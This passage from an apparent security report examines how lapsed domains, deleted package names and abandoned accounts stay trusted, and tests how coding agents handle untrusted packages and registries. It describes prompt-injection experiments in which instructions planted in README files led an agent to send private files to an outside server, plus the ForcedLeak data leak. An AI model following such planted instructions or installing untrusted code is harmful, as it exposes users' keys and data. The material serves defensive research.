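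That can't be the whole explanation, since GitGuardian finds millions of secrets on GitHub every year. The counts differ partly because Holzbauer's team included only credentials that it could confirm as working in the skills it downloaded, while GitGuardian counts every secret in a year's published changes, including those that no longer work or that developers have since deleted. Most skills also contain only written instructions, and an agent's keys are more likely to be in its configuration file than in the skill.

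In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens, which serve much the same purpose as API keys, from Salesloft, a sales software company whose products include an AI chatbot. They used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft lasted at least ten days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), and the attackers searched the data for more keys. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own platform, because the tokens belonged to connections that the companies had approved. The case shows how much harm a connected tool's tokens can do, but it does not show that anyone had forgotten about them.

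### Accounts of companies that have closed

When a company closes, its accounts with online services may stay open. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (January 2025), Ayrey, a co-founder and the chief executive of Truffle Security, described how he had bought a failed startup's domain and signed in to some of its former employees' accounts.

The accounts used "Sign in with Google", which logs people in to other services by confirming their email address and company domain. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can set up Google's business email for it and recreate the old employees' addresses. A service that recognises people only by their address will then let the buyer into the old accounts. Ayrey got into accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and into personnel systems that held tax documents and social security numbers. He couldn't read old emails or files stored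 with Google, because the new Google accounts started empty.

Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. Assuming that each company had ten employees who each used ten services, he estimated that 10 million accounts were at risk. This is a rough guess. By his own estimate, only half of startups use Google for email, which would reduce the total to five million. He also tested only one domain, and the services let him into existing accounts only "sometimes", according to SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over*. His test proves that the problem is real, but we can't tell from it what share of old accounts a buyer could open.

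Google declined to fix the OAuth flaw when Ayrey reported it in autumn 2024. It reopened the case in December, after a security conference accepted his talk, and paid him $1,337. Ayrey understood that a fix was coming, but Google later said that none was necessary, according to SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*.

Google argues that services already have a safe way to recognise users. With each login, Google also sends an identifier called "sub", which it says never changes and never passes to another account. A re-created employee account would have a different "sub", so a service that checked it could refuse access to the original employee's data. Ayrey replied that the identifier is unreliable. An engineer at a large technology company had told him that it changed in about 0.04% of logins, which locked out hundreds of users a week.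 SC Media gives the figure as 0.4%. Google says it has seen no evidence of such changes, and neither side has published data that would settle the matter.

Even if the engineer is right, services can do more than Ayrey suggests. A service could ask for further proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone, only when the identifier has changed. That would inconvenience very few people, and Ayrey recommends a similar step for password resets.

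Google's answer doesn't help with some services that let anyone with an address at the company's domain join its shared workspace, because a stranger who joins as a new employee has no earlier "sub" to compare. Ayrey therefore asked Google to add a permanent identifier for each organisation, so that a new owner who set up the domain would get a different one. Google now warns developers in its technical reference not to identify users by email address, but the only identifier it lists there for organisations is still the domain name.

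Google also advises companies to delete their accounts with outside services before they close. This would work, but a failing startup may have nobody left to do it, and former employees usually can't once they lose access.

### Keys that expire

An expiry date disables a forgotten key without anyone having to remember it. A website, for example, proves its identity with a private key and a certificate that is valid only for a fixed period. In 2025, GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them to trusted certificates. About half of these keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but by September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid.

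That is roughly one in nine, whereas 64% of GitGuardian's 2022 secrets still work. The comparison is imprecise because the keys leaked at different times and some owners may have revoked their certificates early. But the owners' vigilance probably explains little of the difference. When the researchers wrote to 600 affected organisations, fewer than 10% replied, and the certificate issuers had to revoke the remaining certificates.

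Some credentials last only hours or minutes. A program proves its identity to a central system, receives a temporary token and requests another when that one expires. A thief who copies a token can use it only briefly. The charges behind the $82,000 bill averaged about $1,700 an hour, so a token that expired after an hour might have limited the loss to about that much. Short lifetimes offer less protection against an attacker who is ready to copy all the data at once.

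GitGuardian recommends temporary credentials for AI agents as well as for older software. To use them, a company has to run a system that issues them, and the outside service has to accept them. This is more work than pasting a key into a file. Until companies can make the switch, GitGuardian advises them to keep their keys in a central store and replace them automatically. Many don't manage this. Among customers of GitGuardian's key management platform, 60.4% of the problems it flagged were secrets that the company should already have replaced.

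A temporary token may also depend on a permanent credential. Google's access tokens have a fixed lifetime, but a program that works while the user is away can hold a *refresh token*, which it exchanges for new access tokens. According to Google's reference, a refresh token comes with a stated lifetime only if the user has granted access for a limited time. An agent that checks a calendar every night could therefore keep its access long after the user has forgotten granting it.

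Short-lived tokens don't help if the system issues them to the wrong person. npm's trusted publishing replaced stored keys with temporary ones, but for some packages, anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub project name could have obtained the temporary keys. Similarly, if someone buys a failed company's domain, Google will confirm the old email addresses for the buyer at every login.

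## What agents inherit from older failures and what they add

The table below compares the cases covered so far, with the older ones first. Dependency confusion, one of the older weaknesses, has also led to a real attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a public package called torchtriton that shared its name with an internal component of the machine-learning software PyTorch. The package stole login keys and environment variables from people who followed the standard installation instructions.

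| What lapsed or was never owned | Who still trusted it | What an agent did | Type of evidence | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sites behind forgotten DNS records | Visitors and search engines | No agent involved | Scans and observed attacks | Yes |
| Deleted storage buckets | Installed software and build scripts | No agent involved | Registration experiment | None reported |
| Expired content-delivery domains | Websites that loaded files from them | No agent involved | Observed attack | Yes |
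| Private package names unclaimed in public registries | Companies' build tools | No agent involved | Registration experiment | Attack on PyTorch users |
| Deleted PyPI package names | Projects and plugins that listed them | No agent involved | Registration experiment and attack | Yes |
| A maintainer's expired email domain (ctx) | PyPI's password reset system | No agent involved | Attack | Yes |
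| An expired domain in Salesforce's policy | Salesforce's web app | Put customers' email addresses in an image request | Test with a purchased domain | None reported |
| Lapsed and never-owned names in suppliers' documentation | Suppliers' websites | Installed the researchers' packages | Scan and registration experiment | One malicious package, with no known installation by an agent |
| An npm name that a model invented | 237 projects with copied skills | Possibly installed it about a dozen times | Registration experiment | None reported |
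| Abandoned GitHub accounts behind skills | Two skill marketplaces | Not tested | Scan and check of which names were free | None reported |
| Abandoned GitHub accounts behind MCP servers | Four server registries | Not tested with a lapsed name | Scan | None reported |
| Extension names unclaimed in Open VSX | AI code editors | Nothing (people installed them) | Registration experiment | None reported |
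| Deleted Hugging Face accounts | Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues | No agent involved | Registration experiment | None reported |
| Unregistered domains in search results | Search engines | Not tested | Scan | Unclear |
| Ordinary domains used as placeholders | Documentation and skills | None shown | Observation of live sites | Yes, against people |
| Web domains that models invented | The models' answers | Not tested | Model test and watchlist | Yes, against people |
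| Old Google keys that gained access to Gemini | Google | No agent involved | Scan | Large bills, cause uncertain |
| A failed startup's domain | Services that accept Google logins | No agent involved | Test with a purchased domain | None reported |

No public report shows an agent acting on a name that a criminal held, although criminals exploited five of the six older weaknesses and researchers got agents to act on lapsed or unowned names in the Salesforce and documentation studies. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that at least one site was directing visitors, human or AI, to live malware. This is probably the Clerk case, in which nobody has shown that an agent installed the malicious package. Such attacks may also be hard to recognise, because a company that finds stolen credentials may not know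 whether a developer or an agent ran the command unless something recorded it, as Hertz's test packages did.

### Old weaknesses in new lists

Like older allowlists, catalogues of agent skills have no expiry dates, and they have grown too quickly for anyone to check by hand. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of how much skills help agents, counted about two million skills, including duplicates, in marketplaces, partner lists and GitHub projects. On the busiest day, 7 April 2026, 33,692 new ones appeared. The researchers could download the full folders of only 767,430 skills, or 38%. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private, but some entries never had files and some downloads failed, so the missing 62% doesn't show how many entries are dead, let alone how many a stranger could claim.

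Users still judge a skill mainly by its name and apparent popularity, because they have little else to go on. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) points out that skills have no registry, version numbers or record of origin. It traced 2.2 million cases in which a GitHub project adopted a skill and found that a few projects were the source of almost all the copies, but their star counts did not identify them. Seddik built a model to predict which projects others would copy from. Reviewing the 100 projects it ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 projects with the most stars.

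People also pass skills on without formal review, according to *GitSkills* (2026), the dataset Seddik used. Just over half of the dataset's skill files are exact copies of another file. A copy doesn't change when the original publisher's account gets a new owner, but it keeps any wrong package name, which is how one invented npm name ended up in 237 projects.

Files written for agents can also have no one responsible for them. The llms.txt specification provides no way to sign a file or check its integrity, according to webhosting.today. Three website plugins wrote 28 of the 110 hosting companies' files it examined, and one of these plugins creates the file by default. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 2.54% of the files it collected, or almost 15,000, were on parked domains and promoted those domains to agents. Someone evidently expects agents to read these advertisements,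 though many of the domains may never have had a previous owner.

*Package security problems for AI agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that agents make old attacks on package names worse because they choose packages "without a human glancing at the name". The added risk depends partly on how well agents check names themselves.

### Tests of agents' install decisions

Bagmar and Saraf gave coding agents small Python projects and asked them to install everything the projects needed, without mentioning security. The projects' files contained a misleading package name, an untrusted source or a version with a known security flaw. They tested nine combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that runs the model's commands, such as Claude Code or Cursor. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing the package. The following table shows their main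 results, summed over all nine combinations.

| Problem | Runs in which agents caught it | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 (99%) | 97–100% |
| Misspelling in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 (100%) | 100% |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) | 7–100% |
| Dependency confusion | 55 of 90 (61%) | 0–100% |
| Untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 (33%) | 0–100% |
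| Untrusted source listed inside a dependency file | 25 of 90 (28%) | 0–100% |
| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 (19%) | 0–100% |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 (0%) | 0% |

The agents were very good at spotting ordinary misspellings and much worse at questioning where a package came from. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attempt to use an untrusted registry or hidden source, but the other eight combinations of model and tool caught only 42 of 240, about 18%. Bagmar and Saraf's claim that agents install from such sources "almost unconditionally" is therefore slightly too strong. The agents differed even more sharply on dependency confusion. The combinations known to use Claude models caught it in all 50 runs, while OpenAI's models in Codex and Cursor's automatic model selection caught it in only 5 of 40.

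The same model could also behave very differently in another harness. Opus 4.8 caught the local untrusted registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the registry at an outside address in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI, but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either because the harnesses differ in many ways.

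No agent refused a version with a known flaw. Opus 4.8 often named the flaw, but only after installing the package. In a smaller test, an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. The model evidently had information about the flaw but didn't use it during a routine installation. Instructions to examine package names and sources raised detection of a hidden source by OpenAI's models in Codex from 0% to 93%, but had no effect on how those models handled versions.

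The results for sources were similar with npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager. Of the three models tested there, only Opus refused an untrusted source before installation, and only on npm with an outside address.

Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, but the results don't consistently favour Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test, which may do better. More importantly for this report, none of the tests used a lapsed name. When a stranger re-registers a deleted package, the name is spelt correctly and the package comes from the usual registry, so an agent with perfect scores for names and sources could still install it.

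Researchers rarely test dangers that develop slowly. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that span more than one session. Chu's search mostly excluded company reports, where much of the evidence on lapsed names appears, but those reports contain few controlled experiments.

### Do agents act on text that people would only read?

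The best evidence that agents follow instructions planted in documents comes from experiments. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added instructions to README files, the introductory documents of software projects, telling an agent to send private files to an outside server. Claude's computer-use agent did so in up to 85% of trials, depending on the instructions' wording and placement. Some versions of the instructions had only seven trials each, and the Claude models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

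Bagmar and Saraf cite a more modest result from Qu and colleagues. Openly malicious instructions never worked against coding agents with strong defences, but the same content hidden in documentation worked in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

People can miss such instructions too. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, to review three of the altered README files each, and none identified the planted instructions as suspicious. But the researchers hadn't asked them to look for security problems. The participants also only had to comment on the text, so the study didn't measure how many would have sent away their own files.

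Developers usually open an installation guide intending to run its commands, and many people paste them without checking. The victims of torchtriton did nothing unusual, and ClickFix pages work because people follow instructions they don't understand. Agents therefore add less risk here than a comparison with someone who only reads the guide would suggest. The added risk is greater when the text was never meant to contain commands, as with the hostile sales lead in the ForcedLeak test. An employee who read that lead would have been very unlikely to look up other customers' email addresses and send them to a stranger.

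In the install tests, agents often accepted a dangerous instruction in the project's own documents but rejected one in a program's output. In another of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, an error message told the agent to install an unrelated package, and the agent refused in every run of all nine combinations. These results show that Hertz's team was too sweeping when it wrote, according to Slashdot, that "an agent doesn't distinguish between a page and a command". Agents are likely to trust a supplier's outdated documentation as they do a project's own documents.

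### Do speed and less review make matters worse?

Bagmar and Saraf argue that careless installation has caused less harm partly because developers glance at a command before pressing Enter. Agents can remove that step. In the tests, Copilot CLI, Codex and Cursor ran commands without waiting for a person to approve each one. The large difference between harnesses also suggests that a check before installation matters, though it doesn't show how much a human check would help.

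Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on the same projects, so their results can't show that agents install more dangerous packages than developers do. Hertz, quoted by Schneier, says that the people who supervise agents don't question suppliers' documentation either.

Build servers were installing packages without supervision long before agents existed. They do it whenever a project changes, and the malicious update to pingdomv3 targeted such a server. However, a build server normally works from a list that a developer wrote, while an agent can find a new package name during a task and install it before anyone has listed it. This change probably matters more than the time saved on each installation.

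Speed matters most when a malicious package is available only briefly. Bagmar and Saraf mention a 2026 attack in which malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours, though nobody knows how many came from agents. A stranger who holds a lapsed name can often wait much longer, as the ctx and storage-bucket cases showed, so a slow developer can be exposed to the attack as well as a fast agent.

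Agents can also review their work quickly when asked. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all 10 runs of one test, then identified the problem in all 10 when the researchers asked for a security review. By then the package's code had already run, so the review could help with cleanup but couldn't prevent the theft of a key.

### Do agents have more access than older software?

Coding agents often have broad access. Seddik notes that skills run with their user's permissions, and in Bagmar and Saraf's tests the agent also inherited the developer's environment, which can include API keys and cloud credentials. The agent in Kao and colleagues' study could use a terminal, read files and connect to the internet, and this combination allowed an instruction in a document to cause a data leak.

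For packages, though, most of this access is not new. Code that a developer installs with pip has always been able to run with the developer's permissions, and the ctx and torchtriton packages stole environment variables with no agent involved. An agent that installs a stranger's package may add to the number of installations, but the package doesn't automatically gain more access than if a person had installed it.

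Agents make a bigger difference to web pages, forms and tool descriptions, which normally can't use the reader's permissions. In ForcedLeak, text from a stranger with no access to the customer database could direct an agent that had access. This case is the strongest support for the claim about permissions, because the same text would have had no such effect in an ordinary database field.

Whether an agent has broad permissions depends on how people set it up, which varies between companies. The published results of Hertz's study don't show which keys or internal systems the agents could have reached, so we can't tell from them how much damage a malicious package would have done.

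### Do agents repeat old names from training?

A model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model may recommend a name that was safe then but has since lapsed. The best evidence concerns old versions of packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 programming tasks that required no particular package and recorded which versions they chose. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

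The results depended heavily on where the packages came from. Opus and DeepSeek both chose outdated versions in all their runs with GitHub Actions, which has no command for looking up the newest version. Neither model chose outdated versions with npm or PyPI, where they usually used commands that fetch the newest release or wrote version ranges that allow it. With the Java registry Maven, the rate was 20% for Opus and 63% for DeepSeek. Some of the old versions were sensible choices, because newer ones would not have worked with the rest of the project.

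Public code changes also suggest that agents choose versions less carefully than people. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes. Agents selected versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. Agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people's fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. But people and agents may have been doing different work, and a developer replacing old packages will fix more vulnerabilities than an agent asked to add a feature.

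None of this shows that agents often recall lapsed names. A package can have an old version and still belong to its original owner. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models worked out the correct name of a popular package from a project's code, even though the project's documentation didn't mention it. People also keep using old or wrong names. The deprecated package sklearn had almost 1.8 million downloads in 30 days, despite a notice to install scikit-learn instead. Automated systems may account for many of these downloads, but people presumably wrote their instructions.

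An agent could also look up a name every time it uses one, which few people would have the patience to do. Opus consulted the Maven registry before choosing a version in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14 of 30. Sharma and colleagues then added a program that checks each choice against the registry and blocks outdated versions and nonexistent names. It corrected 93% of Opus's runs with outdated versions and 96% of DeepSeek's. Giving a model more information is less reliable. In a study by Djire and colleagues, which Sharma's team cites, supplying models with retrieved information reduced invented package names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

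A correct lookup doesn't help if the model rejects the result. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that the checking program's advice was a prompt injection, often because the recommended version was newer than anything in its training data. It usually accepted the advice in the end, but in two runs it kept the old version. Opus never raised this suspicion. Claude Code instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while DeepSeek's harness showed them as errors without naming their source.

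Checking for the newest version also doesn't establish who published it. If a stranger re-registers a deleted package, a rule against outdated versions could cause the agent to choose the stranger's release. The agent would have to compare the current owner with the one the developer originally trusted. Neither experiment tested whether agents can do this, and the necessary records are often missing.

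## Ways to keep trusted lists current

Companies can keep the ownership records that most allowlists lack, and several other defences work without such records.

### An owner and an expiry date for every entry

A company can make one employee responsible for each entry and record which outside organisation holds the name, why the company needs it and when the approval ends. On that date the software removes the entry unless the employee has checked that the same organisation still holds the name and renewed the approval. This could have caught the expired domain in Salesforce's policy, since apparently no product still used that domain. It would also have removed Northfield's DNS record soon after the open day.

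Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how many records were out of date in systems that rely on domain ownership, with and without expiry dates. Maven Central lets whoever controls example.com publish Java packages under the name com.example. It checks control of the domain once, and 15% of its namespaces had outlived the domain ownership they were based on. The Ethereum Name Service links domains to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method also checks only once, and 24% of those links were out of date. Website certificates expire after a fixed period, and only about 3% of those for newly created domains were out of date. The Ethereum service's newer method checks the domain's records at every use, so it leaves no outdated links.

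Expiry may not explain the whole gap, because the systems differ in other ways and the certificate figure covers only new domains. But issuers had revoked only 4.3% of the outdated certificates, so without expiry dates most of the others would probably have stayed valid for much longer.

These percentages describe one point in time, not the yearly chance that an entry lapses, which no published study appears to have measured for allowlists. Suppose a company's list has 200 entries and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in a year. On average, two entries would lapse each year. If lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the company finds lapsed entries only at a yearly review, each goes unnoticed for about six months on average, and the list contains about one lapsed entry on average. Quarterly reviews cut the average delay to about six weeks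 and the average number of lapsed entries to about 0.25. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumed 1%.

| Yearly chance that an entry lapses | Chance of at least one lapse in a year | Average lapsed entries with yearly reviews | Average lapsed entries with quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 87% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3% | 99.8% | 3 | 0.75 |

Real lapses often happen in groups, for example when a supplier closes and several of its domains expire together. This doesn't change the averages, but it makes a year without any lapses more likely than the table shows.

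If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing 200 entries takes about 33 hours a year when done yearly and about 133 when done quarterly. The larger problem is that people may renew entries without checking them, especially if letting an entry expire would break something customers use. The employee responsible for an entry may also leave, so the company has to reassign entries as it would any other duty.

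### Automatic checks for a new owner

A program that checked all 200 entries every day would detect a lapse about half a day after it happened, on average. It could compare a domain's creation date, registrar and name servers with those recorded when the company approved it. For most generic domains, it could report an expiry weeks before a stranger could register the name. Like PyPI's checks on maintainers' email domains, it would probably miss sales and some auctions.

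Signs of neglect can give an earlier warning. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a way to build an allowlist from links on trusted websites. The method excludes any domain that has used an expired certificate, lost some of those links or shown a parking page. The content-delivery domain that Shady Squirrel acquired had returned nothing for years, so even a simple test for dead addresses would have warned the media sites well in advance. Strict rules also exclude domains whose honest owners once forgot to renew a certificate, and a company that depends on one of those domains would have to make an exception.

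A website can also check outside addresses while people are using it. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) presents a system that does this, partly to deal with script domains that expire and get new owners. A small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and checks with the website's server whether the destination still meets the operator's conditions. If it doesn't, the system blocks the request for all visitors and alerts the operator. In simulations on 450 domains, the system added hundreds of milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to later ones.

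The system has two weak points. If the browser repeatedly fails to reach the server, it stops checking and lets requests through. And because the server does the checking on visitors' behalf, a domain might pass by sending the server a clean script and visitors a malicious one.

A tool can compare how successive versions of a package reached the registry. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. For example, it refuses a version uploaded by hand if an earlier one carried a signed record of an automated build. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the rule on the latest versions of npm packages. The rule blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones.

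Version 6.3.1 of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks in which intruders used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of those releases, all in packages whose earlier releases carried stronger evidence. A simpler comparison of publishers' account names caught none of the 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher was known, because the attackers had used the maintainers' accounts.

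Comparing account names should work better against someone who re-registers a deleted package name, because they would normally publish from a different account. Santos-Grueiro didn't test this. The comparison would not have stopped the ctx attack, in which the intruder got into the owner's account through an expired email domain. PyPI names a publisher only for uploads with a signed record, so most packages in the study had no publisher name to compare.

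### Pinning to a content fingerprint

If a developer records a package's fingerprint, installation will fail when a new owner substitutes other code under the same name. Fingerprints would have protected existing users of deleted PyPI packages and of files in abandoned storage buckets, if those users' software had checked the fingerprints.

Pinning a fingerprint is safer than pinning a version label, because somebody may be able to point the label at different code. *Dependency cooldowns* describes how attackers did this to many version labels of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026. A project that had pinned one of those labels would have received the new code, unlike a project that had pinned the fingerprint.

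Pinning can't help with the first installation. When an agent installed one of the packages from Hertz's study, there was no earlier copy to compare it with, and a fingerprint recorded that day would have matched the stranger's code.

#### The conflict with security updates

Pinning a package to one version blocks security fixes as well as code from a new owner. For example, a project that had pinned an older 6.x version of semver would have kept installing the vulnerable version after the maintainers published the fix in 6.3.1, until somebody changed the pin. That person would then have had to decide whether to trust the newer release. If a stranger had taken over the package in the meantime, the change would have pinned the project to the stranger's code.

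Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, told ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, that "'Patch fast and pin tight' are in structural conflict." He recommends deciding for each dependency, according to what it can reach and how much damage it could do. For example, a company might take only hours to update a package that handles requests from the internet, but keep a code formatter pinned to one version for months.

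Keeping pinned versions current takes knowledge and time that many teams lack. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that many developers don't update even after a public security warning. Agents may not make up for this. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, no agent rejected a version with a known flaw before installing it. A project that relies on pins therefore also needs a program that compares them with published lists of flaws.

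#### Why fingerprints don't work for live web pages

People and agents open a web page to get its current contents, which may differ from yesterday's. The page's fingerprint changes whether a supplier corrects a spelling mistake in its documentation or a criminal replaces the whole text. Pages with dates, advertisements or personal greetings may change at every visit. Even among scripts, only 3% of addresses had unchanging contents in a study of tens of thousands of domains cited by So and colleagues. The web standard for checking fingerprints also doesn't cover ordinary links.

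An agent that follows a search result usually hasn't seen the page before, so it has no earlier fingerprint to compare it with. A company can save approved copies of important pages and direct its agents to those, but somebody has to keep the copies up to date.

### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own store of approved packages, skills or models. Developers and agents download from it, so a stranger who takes over the original name can't change what they receive. A mirror would have protected companies from reused names on PyPI and Hugging Face if they had copied the right files before the names changed hands. Holzbauer and colleagues gave skill marketplaces similar advice.

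Somebody has to approve each new package and update the old ones, and developers have to wait. If the mirror falls behind, it supplies versions with known flaws, which is the same problem a pin has.

A mirror that copies everything automatically offers little protection. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major downstream mirrors of PyPI. PyPI had presumably removed many of them already, but deleting a package from a registry doesn't necessarily delete the copies elsewhere. The figure doesn't apply to companies that choose their packages individually.

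The mirror must also refuse requests for packages it doesn't hold, or it may fetch packages from unknown publishers on a public registry. An agent with command-line access may bypass the mirror by naming another source, and most of the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests accepted an untrusted registry when a project's files pointed to one. The company therefore has to block other registries in its network settings as well as tell the agent which one to use.

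### Waiting periods for new releases

A package manager can ignore any release younger than a certain age, such as three days. This delay, called a *cooldown*, gives researchers and automatic scanners time to find malicious code before most users install it.

The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a smaller review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. After looking at 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases, but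 gives no exact count.

Waiting before installing new releases is the best measured of the general defences, although the figures come from reconstructing past attacks, not from comparing users who waited with users who didn't. The figures are also weak evidence about lapsed names, because all of Santos-Grueiro's cases involved stolen credentials, and several concerned very popular packages, where thousands of people might notice a problem. The malicious versions of ctx, a minor package, stayed on PyPI for ten days, so a seven-day wait would have let the first of them through about three days before PyPI removed the project.

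Waiting before installing a package can help when somebody has only just registered its name. The first installation in Hertz's study came within four minutes, and a strict one-day wait would have prevented it. But an attacker could register a name, publish a malicious package and wait until it is old enough to pass. GitHub acknowledges that a wait does little against code that stays dormant.

#### Use and exceptions

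Few projects used a waiting period before the new default. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them, about 9%, had turned one on by the end of April 2026, most commonly for seven days. None of the 135 had dropped it entirely by then, so the delay was evidently tolerable. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic configuration checker. This suggests that warnings and defaults will spread the practice more than general advice will.

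The main drawback of a waiting period is that it delays useful changes, including security fixes. Dependabot therefore lets security updates skip the wait, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a known flaw. These exceptions work only if somebody has published a warning about the flaw, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one still has to wait.

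Waiting periods have other gaps. pnpm now waits one day by default, but it accepts a younger release if no older one fits. That would let in a newly registered package, which has no older releases. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes immediately. Visual Studio Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours but doesn't delay new installations. *Package managers need to cool down* found no plans for waiting periods in Maven and Gradle, two widely used Java tools.

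#### Who finds the malicious code?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a waiting period works only if someone else installs the package first. It proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Registries could notify maintainers during that time, so that anyone whose account had been misused could stop the release. But if the name has lapsed, the notice might go to the stranger who now controls the account.

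The objection is weaker because security companies also discover attacks. They download new packages automatically, often within minutes, and would presumably continue to do so if everyone else waited. But their scanners can miss code that does harm only on certain machines, and with fewer early users, fewer people would be there to notice it. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages. The later measurements resolve that doubt for attacks that people detect quickly, but not for attackers who delay the harm.

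### Permanent retirement of used names

If a registry never reassigns a used name, an old reference can fail, but it can't lead to someone else's content. This policy would have stopped the takeover of pingdomv3 and the reuse of deleted account names on Hugging Face. It would also have protected the 121 skills that GitHub's rule for popular projects left exposed.

No published study appears to have measured how many attacks name retirement prevents. Holzbauer's count covers the names that remained open under GitHub's partial rule, but not those the rule had protected.

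Permanently retiring abandoned names would block new projects that have a good claim to one, as mypy did on PyPI. *CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, treats PyPI's transfer policy as part of the threat because the policy lets others take over unmaintained packages. But people review these transfers, whereas anyone can claim most deleted names without asking. A registry could end unreviewed reuse and still allow occasional transfers, preferably with a warning to existing users.

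Ordinary domains can't realistically be retired, since the system depends on releasing expired names to new buyers. Package registries that base their names on domains therefore have the same problem. On Maven Central, someone who registers an expired domain can gain the right to publish new versions of the old owner's packages. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 namespaces with new releases after someone had re-registered the domain. These releases aren't necessarily malicious or the new holder's work, because the former owner can keep publishing after losing the domain. Maven Central could retire a namespace when its domain changes hands, but it would have to detect the change first.

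### Limits on trusted destinations and code

A company can also limit the damage in case its list is wrong. It can restrict what an agent can read, which would have left almost nothing to leak in the ForcedLeak test. It can also have coding agents install packages in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without the developer's files and keys and with access only to approved network addresses. A stranger's package would still run there, but there would be little for it to steal. If a key were stolen anyway, a short lifespan would reduce the loss.

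These limits don't require anyone to know who owns a name, so they also help after a sale or a break-in. They become harder to apply as the agent's job grows. An agent that publishes software needs a publishing key, and one that answers customers has to send messages. The company can require an employee to approve such actions, but the employee may not notice a wrong package name.

Official guidance emphasises this kind of restriction. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists supply-chain weaknesses among the ten main risks for AI agents. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says OWASP recommends limiting permissions to one task and a set period, with separate authorisation for each action. Resilient Cyber adds that many organisations have already struggled to manage people's permissions this closely. In August 2025, NIST, the US standards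 agency, proposed security guidelines that would include separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

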